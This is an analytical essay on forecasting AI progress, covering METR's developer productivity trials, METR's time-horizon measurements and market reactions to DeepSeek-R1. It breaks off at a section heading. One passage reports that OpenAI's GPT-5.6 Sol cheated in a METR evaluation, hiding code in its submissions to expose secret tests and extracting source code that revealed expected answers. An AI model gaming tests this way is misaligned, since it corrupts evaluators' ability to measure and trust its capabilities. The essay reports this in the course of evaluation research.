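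Her forecast for the full automation of AI research hardly changed. In January she had given it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026, which other forecasters then told her seemed rather high. After Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again, because research also requires judgment and creativity, and AI systems still seemed worse than people at both.

The second check covers ten tasks in games, event planning, video, game design and mathematics. In each field, Cotra had named one task that she gave AI an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave it a 20% chance of doing. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks by 13 August. Models had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. She thought a third, making a simple visual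 novel, was probably within reach too.

AI agents had arguably completed only one of the harder tasks. They had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but people disputed whether they could also write a paper fit for a leading journal. No agent had organised a wedding. It was unclear whether one had organised a child's birthday party, and the two AI models that helped Cotra with the scoring gave different answers.

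Cotra's forecasts implied that AI would complete five tasks by the end of December. With more than four months left, it has completed between two and five, depending on how generously one counts. That is consistent with her forecasts or with progress somewhat faster than she expected. Cotra herself judges that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

She doesn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events. She chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Agents might therefore complete them early even if AI were still far from automating research, which would bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

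## METR's coding trial: expected and measured speed-up

A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score has to wait for somebody else to publish it. People who use AI in their own work see the results directly, but they can still misjudge whether it makes them faster. In 2025 METR tested this with experienced programmers, who on average got even the direction of the effect wrong.

### How the trial worked

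*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

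Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and tried to break up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Defining the tasks before the coin toss matters because AI can inflate the usual measures of output, for example by producing longer code or by making it easy to split one change into three.

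On the AI tasks, the developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI.

METR compared the times developers reported for each task, including any changes they made after code review. Most developers also recorded their screens. Where both measures existed, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the reported times showed 24%, so careless timekeeping doesn't explain the result.

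The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks took 34% longer on average, but the coin tosses had given them slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. METR corrected for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so allowing AI increased the time by about 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

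### Four predictions and a measurement

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It described the trial's design to them and offered more money for more accurate predictions.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the work | −20% | 80 minutes |
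| Economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Measurement | +19% | 119 minutes |

The most important error is in the second row, because the developers made those estimates after doing the work. Outsiders can easily misjudge work they have never done, and the developers made their first forecasts before they had any results. By the end they had finished eight or nine tasks each with AI, on average, but their estimates had moved only four percentage points towards a measured result that was 43 points from their first forecasts. If METR had scored the first forecasts against these later estimates, the forecasts would have looked excellent, and the developers' impression of the work would have confirmed their mistake.

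The developers were quite good at predicting how long a task would take, which they could observe. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. The effect of AI is harder to observe, because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken under the other condition.

Developers needed the pooled data to learn that they were wrong about the time saved, because even a careful private log would have helped little. A single developer had about a sixteenth of the data, so the confidence interval would be roughly four times as wide on the logarithmic scale. If it were centred on the same result, it would run from about 36% less time to 120% more, which includes the 20% saving that developers thought they had made.

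Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain why the estimates leaned towards a time saving. Some developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. Others noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they presumably got some benefit from it.

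### Why the work took longer

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. It found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten.

One of the five is the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to ignore it, so allowing it could hardly have slowed them down if they had wanted only to save time and had known when it wasn't helping. Two others are how well they knew their projects and how large and complex those projects were, since an expert who already knows which line to change gains little from an assistant that has to search a million lines.

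The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Finally, the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as that an odd-looking line of code had to stay so older data would still work. METR calls its evidence on these mechanisms speculative because it had too few tasks to compare many subgroups reliably.

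### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, but METR randomised tasks rather than people, so the estimate rests on 246 tasks. This makes it more precise for those developers but doesn't make them representative of others. The published confidence interval only just excludes zero, and a method that allows for variation between developers gives a somewhat wider one. Based on the published interval, a 19% slowdown fits the data about 11 times as well as no effect, while the 20% saving the developers estimated is about five standard errors from the measured result. The trial is therefore far better evidence that the developers' estimates were wrong than that AI slowed them down.

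METR largely accepts the objection that the projects were unusual. It says the results are compatible with AI saving developers a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. One developer, new to a tool for running scripts automatically, thought AI had saved him three hours. His estimate is plausible, but the trial gives reason to distrust estimates of this kind.

Another objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools well, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours' practice appeared to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had under-reported their experience, which was more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this person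 down, and including their tasks would reduce the estimated speed-up for the most practised group from 25% to roughly zero.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant raises a more difficult problem. The developer recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and leaving out large, open-ended work, where AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the 19% applies only to tasks that developers were willing to do with or without AI.

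### The second experiment

That problem grew much worse in a new experiment METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but warn readers not to rely on them.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
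|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

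Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If she withholds from the experiment four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the experiment includes only six tasks, and the measured saving is half an hour out of six hours, or about 8%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

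METR thinks these problems probably make its estimates too low, and that developers in early 2026 were gaining more from AI than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The direction of the bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial they badly misjudged its average effect, so their reluctance to work without AI is stronger evidence of what they believe about it than of what it does. They could still be right that it helps more with some tasks than with others.

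*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tries to estimate the size of the bias. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and finds speed-ups between 5% and 25% in different contexts. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers gives about 20%, but the author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer it as a best guess.

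### What workers report

Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they again depend on people judging their own productivity accurately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

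The two measures can differ because people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. If someone spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work, then the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without AI. That counts as a speed-up of 3.9, even if the website has little value.

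METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. (They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less.)

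Respondents estimated their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again to see whether their forecasts match what they later report. A match would not show that the forecasts were accurate, because the first trial's developers made forecasts that roughly matched their later reports of a speed-up, while the trial measured a slowdown.

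METR (2026) also estimated time savings from transcripts of seven of its technical staff's sessions with AI, and got factors between about 1.5 and 13 on tasks done with a coding agent. The analyst regards these as a loose upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was much smaller.

Surveys inside AI companies have produced some of the largest estimates of gains from AI. According to a discussion quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

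The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal Slack polls. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had put little effort into their answers, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

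METR published an estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

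A factor of 12 and a factor of 2 could both be right. If AI made 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, all of it together would take about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50). Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found such a bottleneck in records from 718 other companies. AI agents raised coding productivity, but the companies' software output rose by less because colleagues needed longer to review the code.

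### Ignoring the result and overusing it

The blogger lmorchard, in a post that shares the paper's title, objected that the trial's result contradicted a month of his own AI-assisted coding, but acknowledged that he might be fooling himself. The trial's developers had similar experience, and it had misled them about how AI affected their speed.

Suppose a reader was 90% sure that early-2025 AI saved time for experienced developers on projects like these. She gives the reported slowdown a 3% chance if AI did save them time, because the trial might have a hidden flaw, and a 30% chance if it didn't. Her odds should then fall from 9:1 to 9:10, which lowers her confidence to 47%. If she stays near 90%, she is underreacting to strong evidence, as most participants did in the card experiments. The AI 2027 forecasters were among those who took the trial into account.

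The same reader would be wrong to revise her view of the tools of late 2026 by as much. She might give the 2025 slowdown a 30% chance if the newer tools save time and a 35% chance if they don't, since the older ones could have failed in either case. Her credence that the newer tools save time would then fall only from 90% to 89%. The developers had done most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and stronger models were available before METR published the results in July. The participant who described holding back tasks thought it would be a mistake to still cite the slowdown three months later. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* nevertheless repeats the 19% figure without giving the age of the tools.

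The finding about self-assessment should last longer, because developers still can't see how long a task would have taken the other way. But the size of the error may well change with the tools and the work, so subtracting 39 percentage points from a later survey's estimate wouldn't reliably correct it.

Readers have both overstated and understated the results of the second experiment. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, found posts presenting it as proof of an 18% gain in productivity, although METR had called the data unreliable and the interval included zero. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, but it had gone from 19% more time with AI to 18% less.

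## METR's time horizons: how much the latest points should count

METR's coding trials measured how quickly people work with AI, but it is better known for measuring AI agents working alone. Forecasters rely on those measurements because each notable model adds a new number to compare with the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which began the series, reported that the length of task AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have been faster since 2024. Forecasters still disagree about whether growth has sped up, and the answer makes a large difference to when AI systems could do months of work. The most direct evidence is also the newest and least certain.

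### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt has succeeded. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In the form that METR (2026) gives in a technical note, slightly rearranged, the curve is

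P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A 50% horizon of 12 hours with a β of 0.6, roughly what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. With a β of 1 it would be three hours.

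A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The agent is expected to succeed on about half of such tasks overall, but its chance on any particular one may be far from even. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks the series, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision.

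Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Both objections affect what a 12-hour horizon means, but a biased sample need not affect the trend. If the people METR timed took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would change only if the errors were proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others.

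### The series and its corrections

In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The first five rows of the table come from that revision.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before correction |
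| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before correction |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | Before correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Before correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | After correction |
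| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range | After correction |

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizon for strong models. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the table's last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Opus 4.6 appears to have 2.2 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, but the ratio would be 2.8 if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%.

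When METR changed its set of tasks, its time horizon estimates for some models changed even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Anyone who raised their opinion of GPT-5 because of the increase was reacting to the new choice of tasks.

### The choice of window

METR's January revision gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins. The table applies each to Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, which METR treats as a month of work.

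| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The longest window has the most data, but some of it is of doubtful relevance. That window starts with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which METR didn't re-test on the new tasks and which OpenAI trained quite differently from current models. The window since 2024 is a better guide to the current pace if the pace really has changed, but it contains fewer than 11 leading models, and METR gives no confidence interval for its doubling time. A forecaster who picks a starting year after seeing all three slopes can get almost any answer she already favours, so she should choose the window before she sees the next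 result, or give some weight to all three.

The projections also give a lot of weight to Opus 4.5, because each one starts from that model's score. A trend line needn't pass through the last data point, and Opus 4.5 was well above the long-run line. In its January note, METR has the long-run trend reaching a one-month horizon in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.5 brings the date forward to 2028, even at the slowest rate.

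### Faster progress or noisy measurement

According to the same note, time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its original paper. A seven-month doubling time would have produced only 2.4-fold growth. Growth is also faster on both sets of tasks when measured from a later start date. On the old set, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024.

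There is also a plausible cause, which is AI companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and it works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, credits the method with the gains in coding and mathematics.

The trend is also hard to remove by reanalysing the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

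The main reason to doubt the latest horizons is that they depend on the longest tasks, which METR has measured least well. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. Where METR estimated a task's length instead, it thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. With estimates this noisy, the tasks that look longest will tend to be ones METR overestimated, which would inflate the newest horizons but not the old ones.

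An error of this kind could account for much of the apparent acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and their horizons of 60 and 320 minutes imply a doubling time of 113 days. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, and Opus 4.5's true horizon is 160 minutes, the doubling time becomes 193 days, almost exactly the long-run rate. Errors in the other direction are also possible. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper.

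Equal proportional gains on METR's scale may not be equally hard to make either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The windows since 2023 and 2024 both begin with models in that easy range. This may explain part of their steep slopes, but it can't explain the 113-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, because both models' horizons were already above 30 minutes.

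Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. On a thermometer, one degree is always the same difference in temperature, but nobody knows whether going from a time horizon of one hour to two is as large an improvement as going from eight to sixteen. A forecaster can still predict METR's next number, but she can't assume that a bend in METR's curve reflects a bend in capability itself.

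METR's confidence intervals also give mixed support for an acceleration since 2023. On the new tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the 162 to 223 days for the full period on the old tasks. On the old tasks, the interval since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlaps heavily with the full-period interval. So some acceleration is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain, and the 89-day figure is the least secure of the three.

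### One striking result

When METR published a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, many people took it as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks the score contributed a lot to that impression, but says nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

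We can use the size of the noise to estimate how much the result should have counted. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the slowest trend gives a horizon of 7 hours by then, and the fastest gives 9.7 hours. The estimate of 12 hours is closer to the fast trend, but its confidence interval includes both values. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches the lower half of METR's interval, the result is about twice as probable on the fast trend as on the slow one. Someone who thought the two trends equally likely should therefore raise her probability for the fast one from 50% to about 67%. She should raise it less if she allows for individual models often landing above or below the trend.

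The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the results. In March METR tried several alternatives.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

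Counterintuitively, better results on easy tasks produce a shorter horizon in the second row. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the curve has to flatten to fit that failure, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

The fall on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few problems in RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the difference just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It also found that reasonable alternative methods mostly gave shorter horizons for recent models, though the results stayed within the published intervals.

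### Where the tasks run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the longest ones, the results can rule out a short horizon but can't show how long the horizon is. The upper confidence limit was twice the estimated horizon for GPT-4, 2.3 times for Opus 4.5, and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6.

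METR (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, weeks after introducing it. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In August the tracker had no newer entries and listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and that an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

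A further problem is that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in its June 2026 evaluation than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates of the model's time horizon, which differ in how METR treats such attempts.

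| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

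Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the slowest trend reaches 11.3 hours by late June 2026 and the fastest reaches 28 hours. METR's standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol exactly on the slow trend, while either alternative puts it far above the fast one. A forecaster who planned to use this result to choose between the trends would in effect be choosing a rule for scoring cheating. Each rule has a drawback, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, but a successful cheat doesn't show that it could.

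METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its best competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. That was a sensible way to judge the danger from one model. But because METR relied on the trend to interpret the result, its conclusion is not evidence that the trend has continued.

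### What to do with an unreliable reading

A reading of "above 16 hours" still contains some information at first. Suppose a forecaster is choosing between the slowest and fastest trends and expects measured horizons to scatter around either trend with a standard deviation of a factor of two.

| Time since Opus 4.5 | Chance of a reading above 16 hours, slow trend | Chance, fast trend | Likelihood ratio |
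|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 17% | 42% | 2.5 |
| One year | 61% | 99% | 1.6 |
| Two years | 98% | Almost 100% | 1.02 |

METR tested Mythos Preview at roughly the four-month mark, so that reading was moderate evidence for the fast trend. By late 2027, the same reading would barely help distinguish the two trends, because both predict it. The forecaster should then stop updating on results from the old tasks, no matter how impressive the models that pass them are.

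Until then, she should widen her interval, mostly upwards, since the missing tasks are the long ones. The measurement error r in the formula for weighting new data has grown, so each new reading deserves less weight. Her central estimate then depends more on the earlier trend, and she should become less certain as time passes without a good measurement, even if no reading has fallen outside her old interval.

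She can also change the measure. METR did this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report of 20 November 2026 whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which the models did much worse. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

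Results from a new set of tasks can't simply continue the old series, as the 55% rise in GPT-5's horizon in January showed, so METR has to test some of the same models on both sets to connect them. The results on judgment also help answer a different question from the old horizons. A forecaster who expects research to remain hard to automate because it requires judgment learns little from another doubling on tasks that a program can check, but would learn a good deal if models began to design useful tests.

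Records of real work offer another measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's horizons. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about 9 minutes inside Google. Projections based on METR's scale are more than 30 times longer.

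Part of that gap arises because a researcher who knows the project needs less time for a task than the outsiders METR pays. The growth rate also depends on the chosen success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit is rough with only two points for each month, especially at 80%, where it extends to tasks far shorter than any in the data. Still, the same records could support a claim of either rapid growth or near-stagnation.

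Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores is a third alternative. METR's November study of the company found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if only the public models are counted, a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the scores without any change in the underlying rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on data from Anthropic's unreleased models.

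Forecast dates depend on whether the latest points reflect a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration. If a forecaster expects five more doublings at 131 days each, the wait is 654 days. A jump of one doubling shortens it to 523 days, while a lasting twofold acceleration shortens it to 327.

According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

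Forecasters nevertheless reacted strongly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several who were newly alarmed about the next year or two, along with one sceptic who thought the report left out too much. Cotra, who was among those alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

How much each forecaster should have revised his view depends on what he had expected. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That is below METR's whole interval, so a large revision of his estimate for this index was reasonable. Thezvi had already expected rapid acceleration and made only a minor update.

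## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5: reactions to single releases

METR's results can be compared against a trend, but many investors, journalists and officials revise their views about AI when a single release surprises them. In 2025, two releases moved opinion in opposite directions. After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January, investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips. After GPT-5 came out in August, commentators argued that progress had stalled. Chip sales and AI capabilities both went on to grow quickly, so both reactions now look like mistakes, though they may have been reasonable given what was known at the time.

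### What the $6 million covered

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and anyone could download and run it. As Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* notes, OpenAI's comparable model, o1, beat R1 on only six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both scores. Yet OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while DeepSeek charged about $2.20. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

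Many people also quoted a training cost of about $6 million. The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes V3, the earlier model from which the company made R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

| Item | Cost | Part of the $5.576 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run for V3 | $5.328 million | Yes |
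| Training V3 to handle longer texts | $0.238 million | Yes |
| Final adjustments to V3 | $0.01 million | Yes |
| Turning V3 into R1 | $0.3 million to $1 million | No |
| Earlier research and test runs | Not published | No |
| Staff | Not published | No |
| Buying the company's chips | About $1 billion, unconfirmed | No |

The lower figure for R1 comes from a later peer-reviewed account cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), and the higher one is Epoch AI's estimate. The $1 billion is a rough figure that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, based on reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced chips.

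Epoch AI found $5.576 million quite plausible for a model of V3's design. The mistake was to compare one training run with everything US companies were spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs behind its released models. Comparing single runs is fairer. Taboga quotes estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By these figures, V3 was roughly 5 to 30 times cheaper rather than several hundred times cheaper.

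### The fall on 27 January

Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January and at $118.51 on Monday, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The 17% fall erased about $590 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company. Taboga calculates that an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1% over the same period and the S&P 500 only 1.5%. Shares in Amazon and Meta, which buy very large numbers of chips, rose slightly.

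This pattern suggests that investors were thinking specifically about demand for chips. If one company can train and run a leading model for much less money, its rivals may buy fewer chips. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise* summarises a report by analysts at the investment bank Cantor, who described fears that spending on chips had peaked. The analysts disagreed with those fears, expected demand to grow, and recommended buying Nvidia shares. Taboga cautions that many companies were reporting earnings at the time, so the price changes don't isolate the effect of R1.

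The training cost does not easily explain the timing of the market's fall, because DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier, in December, and R1 had been out for a week. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart. Since December, investors had learned that R1 was popular and that outsiders rated it highly, but hardly anything new about what it cost to train.

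### A trend that investors could have known

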